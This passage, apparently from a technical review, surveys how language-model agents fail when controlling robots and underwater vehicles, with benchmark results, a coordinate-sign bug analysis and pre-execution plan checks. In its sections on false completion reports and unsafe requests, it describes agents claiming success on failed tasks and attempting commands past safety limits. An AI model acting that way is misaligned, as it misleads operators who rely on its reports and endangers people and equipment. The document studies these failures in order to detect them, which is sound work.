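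| Literal obedience | Well-formed calls that follow an instruction into danger | A straight path to the foundation, as instructed, through a diver's position |

Published classifications divide errors slightly differently. *Robobench* (2025) separates missing steps from wrong objects and from spatial mistakes, such as twisting a tap the wrong way. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has six categories and lets one plan fall into several, which is sensible because one error can cause another. If the vehicle takes its photograph too early and the model then reports success, the log contains two errors, but the developer should start with the first. A wrong duration or route counts as a wrong parameter, although finding one requires predicting the vehicle's motion.

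The frequency of each error varies greatly between models. Cardenas and colleagues gave four models from early 2026 the same eight ROS 2 tools. Malformed parameters accounted for 38% of failures with Llama 4 Maverick and 8% with Claude Opus 4.6. On the wheeled robot, Llama 4 failed in about 66 of 200 runs and Claude in 27. If the same percentages applied there, malformed parameters would have caused about 25 of Llama 4's failures and two of Claude's.

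Another 26% of failures came from using the wrong kind of call, such as publishing on a topic when the robot expected an action. This is harder to notice than a malformed number, because the log may show that a message was sent without an error even though the robot didn't move.

Language models often invent actions when they have no list of what the robot can do. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), which ran its missions in Gazebo with PX4, nearly half of the actions from a planner without a list of skills did not exist. Adding a list reduced the rate of false dispatches, meaning commands that should never have gone out, from 53% to 23%. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), eleven models flying simulated drones made 14,769 function calls, of which only four were to nonexistent functions. Those models had a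 formal description of each of the 98 functions available. The two studies measured different things, but a complete list of functions seems to prevent most invented names.

A list does not stop a model from inventing a value. In one test in *Physical Agentic AI*, a corrupted message gave a position as "not a number". Without a check on its commands, the language model estimated a position from the surrounding text and sent a rover there. In eight missions with a deliberate fault, the unchecked system sent the faulty command every time, and a robot moved in six. An invented coordinate looks normal in a log, so the developer should check that each coordinate in a call matches one supplied by the operator or an earlier function.

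Repeated calls are easier to find. *HospitalBench* (2026), a test of robots in a simulated hospital, counts a call as repeated if its function and inputs match those of an earlier call in the same sub-task. This definition needs an exception for sensor readings, since reading the depth twice is normal. The benchmark also records whether the model changed its call after a failure, which helps to show whether it is stuck. With ROSClaw, 19% of failures involved resending a blocked command unchanged. The share was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama 4, and the software had no automatic limit on retries. Unlike a wheeled robot, which stands still during such a loop, an underwater vehicle may drift.

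Writing a plan first seems to help agents avoid doing steps in the wrong order. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) tested a ROS agent on multi-step tasks, with 20 runs per condition. In its weakest set of results, successes rose from 8 to 12 when the agent wrote a plan first. They stayed at 12 when software stored the plan and rose to 15 when the software also constrained execution. With so few runs, the increase from 12 to 15 could be due to chance.

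### How "10 metres deep" becomes a command to rise

A parameter can also go wrong after the language model has produced it correctly. Besides the opposite vertical axes mentioned earlier, ROS 2 and many vehicle programs list the horizontal coordinates in a different order. *UGSim* (2025), a simulator for underwater gliders, has to convert between the two conventions because its equations of motion use north, east and down, while Gazebo uses east, north and up. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) describes the same need for a drone running PX4. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that ArduPilot also controls height with an axis that points down.

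If x, y and z are the ROS coordinates, the conversion is

north = y, east = x, down = −z

Suppose the vehicle is 2 metres deep, the operator asks for 10 metres, and a programmer has left out the minus sign.

| Stage | Correct software | Missing minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's call | set_depth(10) | set_depth(10) |
| ROS 2 message, up positive | −10 | −10 |
| Autopilot setpoint, down positive | +10 | −10 |
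| Measured position, down positive | +2 | +2 |
| Setpoint minus measurement | +8, so push down | −12, so push up |
| Result | Vehicle settles at 10 metres | Vehicle rises to the surface |

The faulty setpoint is 10 metres above the sea. At the surface the error is still −10 metres, so the thrusters keep pushing upwards. Unless the autopilot caps the integral term in the control rule, that term also keeps growing, and the vehicle may stay at the surface for a while even after someone corrects the setpoint.

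Some obvious checks miss this fault. The wrapper's range check passes because it receives a depth of 10. A test that sends the vehicle to the surface also passes, since zero is the same in both conventions. If two programs each apply the minus sign, the symptom is the same as if neither did, so adding another minus sign without finding the cause may only move the problem. A simulator can also hide the fault if its depth reading and vertical thrust both have the wrong sign. The simulated vehicle will then settle at 10 metres on the faulty setpoint, while the real one will rise.

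If the whole conversion is missing, the east and north coordinates are also swapped. A target 5 metres east and 20 metres north becomes one 20 metres east and 5 metres north, 21 metres from the intended position. A test target equally far east and north would not reveal the swap, so a good test target has three different, nonzero coordinates. To find the fault in a log, the developer can rewrite the depth at each stage in one convention and look for the first stage where it changes. In the table, this happens between the ROS 2 message and the autopilot.

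Confusing one height or depth reference with another is a common mistake. Ramos Silva and Burke report that mixed height conventions in their own code turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground five times. In one case the zero point had moved because the autopilot reset it to wherever the drone last armed its motors. An underwater vehicle would have the same problem if its software took the pressure at start-up as zero depth. After a restart at 2 metres, a command for 10 metres would take it to 12. Ramos Silva and Burke moved their height conversions into a single function, which also gives a reviewer only one place to check.

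### Feasibility, planning and execution in an underwater test

Ellis and colleagues give the most detailed evidence from underwater robotics on overconfidence and wrong order. Their system stores facts about vehicles, missions and actions in an ontology, a structured database that can also apply rules. Under one rule, a vehicle has the capability "path planning" if it can locate itself and carries a path-planning algorithm. The language model receives the vehicle's capabilities and those each mission requires, then classifies each mission as fully possible, partly possible or impossible.

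The test instruction was to inspect a structure, make a 3D map and identify anodes "which can then be tested". The table gives the number of correct answers in five runs, with and without the list of requirements.

| Vehicle equipped for | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and anode testing | 3 with, 5 without | 1 with, 3 without | 5 with, 5 without |
| Inspection only | 4 with, 2 without | 1 with, 0 without | 5 with, 2 without |
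| Neither | 5 with, 5 without | 5 with, 5 without | 5 with, 5 without |

Without the list, the models had to infer that testing an anode needs an arm, and they often called the partly possible mission fully possible. The list raised the total for this vehicle from 4 to 10 correct answers out of 15. If the list made no difference, a gain this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The corresponding figure for GPT-OSS alone is about 8%.

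On the fully equipped vehicle, the number of correct answers fell from 13 to 9 with the list, though this could more easily be chance. An error there can only understate what the vehicle can do, which wastes a dive but does not endanger the vehicle. Across all three vehicles, the models gave 34 correct answers with the list and 32 without it, so an overall accuracy figure would hide nearly all of the benefit.

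Once the requirements are available, the task is to compare two lists, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without error. The language model would then only have to identify the types of mission the operator wants. Qwen2.5 did this correctly every time and the other two models did so 87% of the time, which would fit 13 runs out of 15. Ellis and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS took the instruction to mean identifying the anodes without testing them. The phrase "can then be tested" allows that reading, so the fault may lie in the instruction. A gap of about two runs is also too small to justify preferring Qwen2.5 for this job.

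For planning, the models received each action's preconditions and effects. Ellis and colleagues used the instruction above and a simpler one that asked only for the inspection and map. The numbers are again out of five.

| Model and mission | All preconditions met | Would complete the mission | No redundant or contradictory steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, anode testing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, anode testing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
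| GPT-OSS, anode testing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama3, inspection | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, inspection | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS, inspection | 5 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-OSS wrote four anode-testing plans without redundant or contradictory steps, but only two of them would have completed the mission. An operator who approves a plan because it looks tidy could therefore easily approve a bad one. Every step in one of Qwen2.5's inspection plans could run, but the plan would not have achieved the goal, so a precondition check alone would have passed it.

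Five runs can reveal a failure but are too few to estimate precisely how often it happens. Two successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, and by the earlier bound, even five successes in five support only a success rate of at least about 55%. The planning results are good evidence that anode testing was much harder than inspection for all three models, but a developer cannot use them to determine whether GPT-OSS would succeed on a third or two thirds of such missions.

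The execution test started from one of GPT-OSS's plans, which had four steps: start mapping, compute a path around the structure, follow the path, and move to a position near the surface. GPT-OSS made only these four calls and needed no correction. Qwen2.5 averaged 7.4 calls, 2.4 of them at the wrong time, and 3.4 human corrections. These figures are consistent with four good calls plus 3.4 that the operator had to correct, about one of which had a wrong name or parameter. An operator supervising Qwen2.5 would therefore have to catch nearly half of its calls.

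In this mission, GPT-OSS turned a correct plan, with its steps already in order, into correct calls, and the ROS 2 functions behind those calls worked together in Stonefish. Nothing failed during the mission, so it did not test how the system would respond to a lost DVL signal or a path it could not finish. Ellis and colleagues designed a separate agent to diagnose faults but left its development and testing for later.

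### False reports of completion

*From Language to Action* (2026) separates a robot's actual success from the success its language model reports. When the model calls a function to end the task, the test software checks the state of the simulated world, because the model's closing message isn't sufficient evidence of success.

Agents often claim to have completed tasks that they failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested how well two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, operate robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed episodes that way. In most of these cases, the agent had not taken another look before making the claim. A separate model, given only the last images the agent had received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It may therefore be worth having a second model check claims of completion,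 provided the developer also measures how often it rejects missions that succeeded.

Reporting failed actions to the agent helped only slightly. The share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and automatic retries lowered it to 75% without improving task success. These percentages would match 14, 13 and 12 out of 16 episodes, so the differences may be due to chance. A weak effect makes sense because a task can fail even when every action succeeds, as when a vehicle reaches its target, turns and saves an image that contains only water.

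Sometimes conventional software produces the false report. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their server had reported to models that a flight plan was complete when it was not. They fixed the server and flew the affected trials again. In the failures that remained, the drone took off and climbed but never left its launch point. They concluded that mission status should come from the component that tracks the mission.

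Software could confirm the turbine photograph by requiring a new image file, a position within half a metre of the planned point, a heading close to south and a detection of the foundation in the image. If all four conditions hold but the model reports failure, the false report is also worth recording, because the model may repeat a finished task and drain the battery.

### Obeying an unsafe request

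A model may also obey a command it should have objected to. In 110 trials, Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven models to fly a simulated drone far outside its permitted zone. The models declined in 48 trials and attempted the flight in 62, and the server blocked every attempt. The log should record refusals and blocked attempts separately. The drone stayed inside the zone in both cases, but in the blocked attempts it did so only because of the server.

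Cardenas and colleagues gave each of their four models 100 prompts, such as "Go as fast as you can", that could lead it to push a wheeled robot past its limits. GPT-5.2 issued at least one blocked command on 9% of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 on 14%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 31% and Llama 4 on 43%. Commands that broke a speed limit typically exceeded it by 22% to 57%, depending on the model.

Some unsafe commands occur because the model was not given the limits. When GPT-5.2 controlled the robot through ROSA, 22% of the prompts led to a blocked command if the tool descriptions left out the speed limits, and 14% if they included them. Developers should therefore check whether the prompt stated the limit before blaming the model for an unsafe command. Software also has to enforce the limits, since stating them did not prevent every unsafe command. However, ROSClaw's standard check did not cover collisions.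 The enforcement must also hold against deliberately manipulated instructions, which are a separate security problem.

### Evidence from a surface vessel and from drones

A model can also adopt an unsafe priority when the request is safe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering Using Vision–LLM Models for Marine Surface Vehicles* (2025), GPT-4o steered a simulated vessel through waves in Gazebo towards a yellow duck, past several buoys. It chose a direction from each camera image, and the thrusters then ran for two seconds. It kept no memory between images. It reached the duck in 7 of 30 runs. The researchers then added a second mode for when the duck was in view, in which GPT-4o wrote a series of movements and checked a new image for a possible collision before each one. This version succeeded in 22 of 30 runs, but the average mission took 672 seconds instead of 483.

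The improvement in that scene is too large to be chance. But every run had the same starting position and buoys, so the improvement may not hold in other scenes. The new version added both a plan and a collision check, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

Two kinds of failure from this test also matter under water. First, GPT-4o sometimes headed for the duck when it should have avoided a buoy, although its prompt contained avoidance rules. The log would show a valid movement command, so the error can be found only by checking the buoy's position. Second, the vessel and the duck drifted while GPT-4o processed each image, which took 4.2 seconds on average. The paper attributes most failures to the resulting mismatch between the image and the actual positions. An underwater vehicle drifting in a current would have the same problem. Recording the time of each image next to the command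 based on it makes this mismatch visible.

The third was an endless loop of stopping and replanning, which occurred when each new plan also failed the collision check. In one run the vessel spent about 50 seconds in this loop. A search for identical calls would miss the loop if each plan differed slightly, so the developer should also look for periods when the vessel gets no closer to the target.

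This definition of success does not suit turbine inspections, because touching the duck counted as reaching it, whereas touching a turbine foundation is a collision. Some of the 22 successes might therefore count as failures in an inspection.

*LEO-RobotAgent* (Chen, Luo and Meng, 2025) compared ways of organising the language model itself. All tests used Qwen3-Max on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. In the "delivery" task, the robot had to carry three bottles to known positions. In "search", it had to find and fetch the nearest bottle. In "handover", it had to find a person, take a further instruction from them and carry it out. Each task ended with a return to the starting point. The table gives the number of perfect runs out of 16.

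| Design | Delivery | Search | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions, written once | 11 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Generated program, run once | 12 | 7 | Not possible |
| Two models: planner and evaluator | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Three models: planner, actor and evaluator | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| LEO-RobotAgent: one model, acting step by step | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| LEO-RobotAgent with one human correction allowed | 13 | 12 | 10 |

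Adding more models made the results worse. The evaluator often called for a new plan when the old one was fine, and the longer exchanges led to missed steps, such as the return to the starting point. Chen and colleagues compared their own design with versions of the others that they had built, although they report spending far more effort tuning the multi-model versions. Their result is at least a reason not to assume that a second language model will catch the first one's mistakes.

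Average scores can mislead. LEO-RobotAgent averaged 7.9 out of 10 on the handover task but completed only 7 of 16 runs perfectly. A similar average for an underwater vehicle could hide runs in which it finishes the inspection but omits the return, after which the vehicle may be lost.

With one human correction, three more runs on each task were perfect. A developer could expect some benefit of this kind on a tethered ROV with live video. On an untethered vehicle, the operator may not learn of the error until after the dive, so the results without correction apply.

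Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3-Max was weak at spatial reasoning and needed explicit guidance on tasks such as turning a robot to face an object. Without this guidance, a simulated drone searching for a building sometimes flew to the edge of the area and pointed its camera outwards. It found the building in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 when the prompt included a worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning. A prompt for an inspection could include an example of a correct position and heading, unless tested code calculates the heading, as recommended earlier.

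In a separate test, a simulated drone found an object and flew above it in 9 of 10 trials. A real drone, which also had to drop a ball into a container, succeeded in 7 of 10. Some of the real drone's failures came from inaccurate flight control and errors in locating the object. Chen and colleagues call the two rates close, but ten trials each are too few to rule out a large difference.

The kinds of error found in these studies should also occur in underwater vehicles, since a malformed call or a false report does not depend on the robot's surroundings. The error rates are likely to differ because the models, functions and tasks are different. Drones and wheeled robots also tend to have faster communication links and better position estimates, so their operators can notice a mistake sooner. A developer can reuse the eight error categories, but has to count the errors again with the vehicle's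 own model, prompt and functions.

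## Finding errors of perception, memory and timing

A well-formed command can still be wrong because the language model misread an image, lost track of where it had already looked, or acted on outdated information. These errors are hard to spot in a log because each command looks reasonable on its own. Most evidence about them in underwater robots comes from OceanGym, a simulated benchmark in which multimodal models steer a vehicle using camera and sonar images.

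### How OceanGym works

In *OceanGym*, Xue, Mao and colleagues (2025) used the Unreal game engine to build a simulated sea about 800 metres square. It contains pipelines, a shipwreck, aircraft debris and wind turbine foundations. They tested models at 50 metres, where there is plenty of light, and at 500 metres, where the vehicle depends on its own lamps and its cameras can see no further than about 10 metres.

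The vehicle has a camera and a sonar facing forwards, backwards, left, right, up and down. The model also receives the vehicle's position, a description of the target and a reference picture. Every 30 seconds, it chooses one macro-action, such as "ascend", "move forward" or "rotate left", or ends the mission with "stop". A mission lasts up to half an hour, which allows 60 choices.

Five of the eight missions are searches for a mining robot, oil drums, an electrical box, a sunken ship and an aircraft. Two are inspections of an oil pipeline and a wind turbine, and the last is an approach to a landing platform marked with an "H". Four of the missions (the drums, the ship, the pipeline and the turbine) were also run in deep water. Each model attempted each mission nine times, three from each of three starting points.

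The model's memory is a sliding window. At each step the model writes a short description of what it has observed, and software stores this with the chosen command. The next prompt includes only the most recent entries, to stay within the model's input limit. If steps were 30 seconds apart, for example, a model with a window of 20 entries would have no record of anything that happened more than 10 minutes earlier.

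### What the distance score measures

OceanGym scores a mission by the vehicle's distance d from the target, in metres:

- S = 100 if d is 30 or less
- S = 100·(100 − d)/70 if d is between 30 and 100
- S = 0 if d is more than 100

A vehicle 44 metres from the turbine therefore scores 100 × 56/70 = 80. If the model detected the target, d is the closest distance at any point in the mission; otherwise, it is the distance at the end. Missions with several target points use a weighted sum.

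Thirty metres is much too far for an inspection. The photograph in the turbine example must be taken from about 3 metres away, yet in OceanGym's deep water a vehicle can earn full marks at three times the range of its cameras. Thirty metres is also too far for docking. The BlueROV2 in the tank test described earlier stopped 7 centimetres from its target, whereas a vehicle 30 metres away has at most located the platform.

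The formula deducts nothing for a collision, although every mission's rules require the vehicle to stay at least 10 metres from all obstacles. In deep water, a vehicle that follows this rule will hardly ever see the turbine, and no vehicle can dock without breaking the rule.

The formula also does not subtract the score a vehicle would get without moving. A vehicle that stayed at a starting point 80 metres from the target would score 29, more than any model averaged. A developer who uses this score should report the result for a stationary vehicle next to it and choose distance limits that suit the job. For the turbine photograph, a vehicle might earn full marks within half a metre of the planned position and no marks beyond 5 metres.

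### Recognising objects with cameras and sonar

Xue and colleagues tested recognition separately from navigation, using 85 scenes at each depth. In 55 of them, the model received views in all six directions, and in the other 30 it received a sequence of images from one camera along a route. The model had to select from a list the objects that were present, and an answer counted as correct only if the selection was exactly right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

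| | Shallow average | Deep, six views: cameras | Deep, six views: with sonar | Deep, sequence: camera | Deep, sequence: with sonar | Deep average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 59.17 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37.88 |
| GLM-4.5V | 54.77 | 36 | 31 | 20 | 33 | 30.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.68 | 36 | 36 | 13 | 33 | 29.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.12 | 27 | 20 | 33 | 33 | 28.48 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 39.09 | 29 | 24 | 43 | 13 | 27.35 |
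| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35.83 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 16.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.61 | 15 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 11.14 |
| People | 100.00 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 90 | 92.35 |

The deep-water average for GPT-5.2 has been corrected to 29.85, the mean of its four scores. The third version of the paper still gives 21.60, but its separate breakdown of GPT-5.2's errors matches the four scores, so the mistake is probably in the average. The correction moves GPT-5.2 from fifth to third, although the models ranked second to fifth are only a few scenes apart and their order could easily change if the test were repeated.

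The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance. Darkness also affected the models more. Their averages fell by 12 to 29 percentage points between shallow and deep water, while people's average fell by 8.

Averaged over the seven models, deep-water accuracy was 26% both with and without sonar, even though sonar should help most in the dark. The effect differed greatly between models. With sonar, GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 10 correct deep-water sequences out of 30, while MiniCPM-V-4.5 dropped from 13 to 4. People improved slightly with sonar, from 78 to 81 correct scenes out of 85.

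The error breakdown below helps explain this. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and cover GPT-5.2 across both depths, with 170 scenes in each column.

| GPT-5.2's answer | Cameras only | With sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 66 | 83 |
| Partly correct | 25 | 13 |
| Missed every object | 40 | 9 |
| Named only wrong objects | 37 | 58 |
| Named objects in an empty scene | 2 | 7 |

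With sonar, GPT-5.2 overlooked far fewer objects but misidentified more. Gemini-3-Pro's errors changed in the same way. Xue and colleagues conclude that sonar helps a model tell whether an object is present but not what it is. The conclusion about presence needs some caution, because false reports in empty scenes also rose, and a model that reports an object in every scene will miss very few. For the turbine mission, a sonar report of "something ahead" may be a good reason to stop, but the model's claim that the object is the foundation needs other evidence.

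General-purpose models were probably trained on few sonar images. A sonar image shows the strength of echoes by range and direction, and an object's outline can change greatly with the viewing angle. Xue and colleagues added a labelled sonar example of each object to the prompt. The examples helped people but did little for the two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o-mini. This may be partly because the sonar was simulated, and partly because the prompt advised the models to consult the sonar image only if they found the colour image difficult.

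The researchers did report significant improvements when they trained YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, on sonar images and gave its results to the language model. This suggests that, for the turbine mission, a trained detector should find the foundation in the sonar image and send the language model a line of text with the object's name, range, bearing and the detector's confidence. The developer would then have to test the detector as well, because the language model is unlikely to notice the detector's errors.

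### Finding the target and remembering the search

The mission scores are much lower than the recognition scores. Among the models, GPT-4o-mini had the best average at both depths, with 18.4 in shallow water and 14.8 in deep water. People steering with a keyboard averaged 100 in shallow water. The paper gives their deep-water average as 69.6, but this is another inconsistent figure, because the four scores listed (40.8, 100, 78.2 and 100) average about 80.

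The mission table covers only GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5V, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Xue and colleagues later added GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro to the recognition test but not to the mission table, and there appear to be no published mission scores for models released in 2026. The low scores are therefore evidence about small or old models. Current models may do considerably better, but nobody seems to have shown this on these missions.

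The scores also vary too much to rank the four models. GPT-4o-mini was the worst at recognising objects but had the best mission averages. It also scored higher on the turbine in the dark (25.1) than in good light (13.9). Its docking score was 19.2 with a standard deviation of 33.3, which is consistent with an average of about 58 from one starting point and zero from the other two. A score of 58 corresponds to a vehicle about 60 metres from the platform.

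Xue and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. The table gives the percentages for six of the twelve combinations of mission and depth.

| Mission | Target not found | Found, then blocked | Recognition error | Memory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine, shallow | 29 | 43 | 21 | 7 |
| Wind turbine, deep | 69 | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| Docking, shallow | 36 | 45 | 3 | 15 |
| Aircraft, shallow | 54 | 8 | 8 | 29 |
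| Sunken ship, shallow | 61 | 4 | 13 | 22 |
| Oil drums, deep | 75 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

In shallow water, models often found the turbine but then failed to complete the mission because something blocked the way. In deep water, they usually did not find it. The percentages for the shallow turbine are only a rough guide because they could be based on as few as 14 failures.

Memory errors look fairly rare, averaging about 11% across the twelve combinations, but the true share may be higher. The researchers classified a failure as "target not found" when the search was ineffective, which could include cases where a model kept returning to the same place because it had forgotten going there. Their examples of forgetting include visited locations and earlier decisions.

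Forgetting hurts the search because a camera covers little ground. At half a metre per second, a vehicle travels 900 metres in half an hour. If it can see 10 metres to either side and never crosses its own path, it views at most 18,000 square metres, less than 3% of OceanGym's area. The search is still feasible, since people got within 30 metres of the deep-water shipwreck every time.

A longer window would keep more descriptions, but the model would still have to work out from dozens of them which areas it had covered. Ordinary software can track this exactly by dividing the area into squares and marking each one the cameras have viewed. It can then give the model the location of the nearest unsearched square. This requires a good position estimate, because with an error of 20 metres the software would mark the wrong squares. OceanGym supplies the vehicle's coordinates, but at sea the position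 estimate may drift.

When Xue and colleagues extended missions from half an hour to as much as three hours, scores rose at first and then levelled off. They attribute the plateau to limits in perception, memory and reasoning, and to the models' lack of drive to explore new areas. Some of the early gain may come from the scoring rule. Once a model has detected the target, only its closest approach counts, so extra time can raise the score but never lower it. On a real vehicle, longer missions also use more battery power.

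Models also received records of earlier missions. In shallow water, this raised scores whether the records came from the same mission with a different starting point or from a related mission. In deep water, records of the same mission helped little, while records of related missions gave a steady improvement. This is surprising, since records of the same mission should be more relevant. One possible reason is that records of failed searches in the dark contain false sightings, which a later run would treat as facts. Stored memories therefore need a source and a date. Tests of searching should also exclude records that contain the target's location.

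A developer can find out which kind of error caused a failed mission by replacing one source of information at a time with correct data from the simulator. If the mission succeeds when the model receives the correct names and positions of visible objects, the fault was probably in perception. If it succeeds only when the model also receives an accurate map of searched areas, memory was part of the problem. Each comparison needs several runs from the same starting points.

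### OceanGym's test in real water

Xue and colleagues tested two parts of their system outside the simulator. One was a YOLO detector trained in OceanGym, which they ran on real sonar images before passing its results to GPT-4o-mini. Recognition improved for some objects that OceanGym contains, but the detector did not generalise well to objects OceanGym lacks. A developer who trains a detector this way should include the site's objects in the simulation and still collect some real sonar images for testing.

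Second, they used the simulator's prompts to direct a real AUV to three objects placed in the water beforehand. Software matched the model's macro-actions to the vehicle's own commands. The paper reports that the model could guide the AUV to the targets but gives no number of runs, success rate or final distances.

The model also had a memory of the surroundings that matched the real site. Under OceanGym's rules, a vehicle goes straight to the target if its memory contains the target's coordinates, so the trial may have tested travel to known points more than searching. The trial is encouraging evidence that the commands carry over to a real vehicle, but it provides only weak evidence about perception and no evidence about how often the system fails.

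The full *OceanGym* paper also lists currents among the things its simulator models imperfectly, although the conference abstract names dynamic currents among the difficulties of working under water. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would cope with drift between decisions.

### Delay as a failure in its own right

At half a metre per second, a vehicle travels 15 metres during one of OceanGym's 30-second decision intervals. In deep water, an object might come into view 10 metres ahead just after the model has chosen "move forward". The vehicle would reach it 20 seconds later, 10 seconds before the next decision. To keep the required 10 metres of clearance, the model would need to detect the object from at least 25 metres, which the cameras cannot do.

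Slowing the vehicle down helps. If its cameras can see 10 metres and it must stay 3 metres from the foundation, it can travel at most 7 metres in each 30-second interval. Its speed must therefore be no more than about 0.23 metres per second, even if it can stop instantly. The 30 seconds is a benchmark setting rather than a measured response time, so a developer can also shorten it, but not below the time the model takes to answer.

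*Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (Pollini, Guterres and colleagues, 2025) measured how long OpenAI's models took to reply to commands for a simulated wheeled robot in Gazebo. The software turned speech into text, sent the text to the model, and converted the reply into a ROS 2 movement command. Across 20 commands, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 0.61 to 3.62 seconds to reply and GPT-4 took 1.25 to 2.53. The paper gives averages of 1.18 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.76 for GPT-4, although the individual times for GPT-3.5 Turbo average 1.10.

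The aim was to reply faster than ROSGPT, an earlier program that passes requests through an extra web server and took 1.29 seconds on average. The paper reports an average reduction of 7%, but its individual times imply about 15%. Either reduction is small compared with the variation between commands. At half a metre per second, a vehicle would travel 1.8 metres while waiting for the slowest reply, more than three times as far as during an average one. The developer should therefore plan for the slowest replies.

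These old models turned one sentence into one short command. A model that reasons about its surroundings takes longer. *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) reports average times per reasoning step, over 100 trials for each model, from 3.27 seconds for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 5.42 seconds for GPT-5.1. The robot in that work travels indoors at 0.1 metres per second and takes 5 to 10 seconds to reach each waypoint. The system requests the next decision as soon as the robot sets off, so most of the reasoning time overlaps with movement. At half a metre per second, a vehicle would finish a one-metre leg in two seconds, before the answer was ready, and the answer would be based on an image from the start of the leg.

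If the model runs on shore and the vehicle has no tether, the acoustic link adds delay. In *Remote Control of a BlueROV using Underwater Acoustic Transmissions*, Ferraresso, Costa and colleagues sent ROS 2 commands to a BlueROV2 Heavy through acoustic modems, placed first 60 centimetres apart in a tank and then about 85 metres apart in a canal. In every configuration, commands reached the vehicle several seconds after the operator's input.

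Sound covers 85 metres in 0.06 seconds. Sending a 14-byte command takes about 0.6 seconds at 192 bits per second and 0.3 seconds at 400, the two rates used. Travel and sending time together account for well under a second, so the rest of the delay probably comes from how the modems package and process the signal. Moving the vehicle closer would barely reduce the delay, but changing the modem settings might, since one signalling method was 0.7 to 0.8 seconds faster than the other. The delay typically varied by less than a tenth of a second, so software could allow for it.

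At 400 bits per second, a compressed 50-kilobyte picture would take about 17 minutes to send, but a 100-byte description would take 2 seconds. A model on shore would therefore have to rely on the vehicle's own perception software to choose and describe what matters.

Sensor data can also be old before the model receives it. The distance a moving vehicle covers between a measurement and the command that relies on it is

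distance = speed × (sensor delay + time to send the data + model delay + time to send the command)

Von Benzon and colleagues list 1.2 seconds for acoustic positioning. Adding an assumed 3 seconds for each of two acoustic messages and 5.4 seconds for the model gives a total of 12.6 seconds. In that time, a vehicle travelling at half a metre per second moves 6.3 metres from its measured position.

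To separate these delays, the developer needs a log of when each measurement was taken, when the model received it, when the model replied and when the vehicle received the command. The clocks on shore and on the vehicle must agree, since a two-second difference between them would look like two seconds of acoustic delay. Ferraresso and colleagues first synchronized their clocks over a network to within 50 milliseconds, then used timing hardware with a theoretical error below one millisecond.

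Pausing the simulated clock while the model generates its answer makes a test too easy, but it helps to identify failures caused by the model's delay. If a mission succeeds only with the clock paused, that delay is probably the cause. To include acoustic delay in a test, a developer can connect the control software to a simulated vehicle through real modems, as Ferraresso and colleagues did with Gazebo and two modems 10 metres apart.

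Their system also shows how delay can lead to lost commands. It sends a new message only when the operator's input changes, and in the trials it did not resend lost messages because they might have arrived too late to be useful. If a "stop" message were lost, the vehicle would keep moving until the operator's input next changed, unless an onboard fail-safe stopped it first.

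## Checking a plan before the vehicle moves

Many of the errors described in the last two sections are visible in the plan, so software can catch them while the vehicle is still at the surface. The checks that need the least computation should run first, because it is pointless to predict the vehicle's motion if the plan calls a nonexistent function.

### One flawed plan and six checks

Suppose a BlueROV2 Heavy waits at the surface 20 metres north of the foundation's north face, pointing south, and a current of 0.2 metres per second flows towards the structure. The camera needs a gap of 3 metres, so the vehicle has 17 metres to travel. Besides set_depth, locate and take_photo, the language model may call two more functions. One is confirm_clear, which asks the operator to confirm that no divers are in the water. The other is move_forward, which runs the thrusters for a given number of seconds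 at the force that gives half a metre per second in still water. In response to the usual instruction, the model writes:

1. set_depth(100)
2. scan_foundation()
3. take_photo()
4. move_forward(34

| Check | What it catches here | What it would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output readable? | The missing bracket in the last line | Any mistake in a well-formed call |
| Does each action exist? | scan_foundation, which should be locate | A real function used for the wrong purpose |
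| Are the parameters within range? | A depth of 100 metres where the site limit is 30 | Any wrong depth above 30 metres |
| Are the preconditions met? | A photograph before the vehicle is in position | A plan that can run but does not achieve the goal |
| Does the plan obey the stated rules? | An approach without confirm_clear | A danger that nobody wrote a rule about |
| Does the predicted motion stay clear of obstacles? | A 34-second move that ends inside the foundation | An obstacle missing from the map |

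The 34 seconds come from dividing 17 metres by half a metre per second. With the current behind it, the vehicle covers about 0.7 metres per second over the seabed and hits the foundation after about 29 seconds. A move of about 24 seconds would be right, provided the autopilot then holds position. The physics check catches the error only if it includes the current. If it assumes still water, it predicts a stop about 3 metres from the face and passes the plan.

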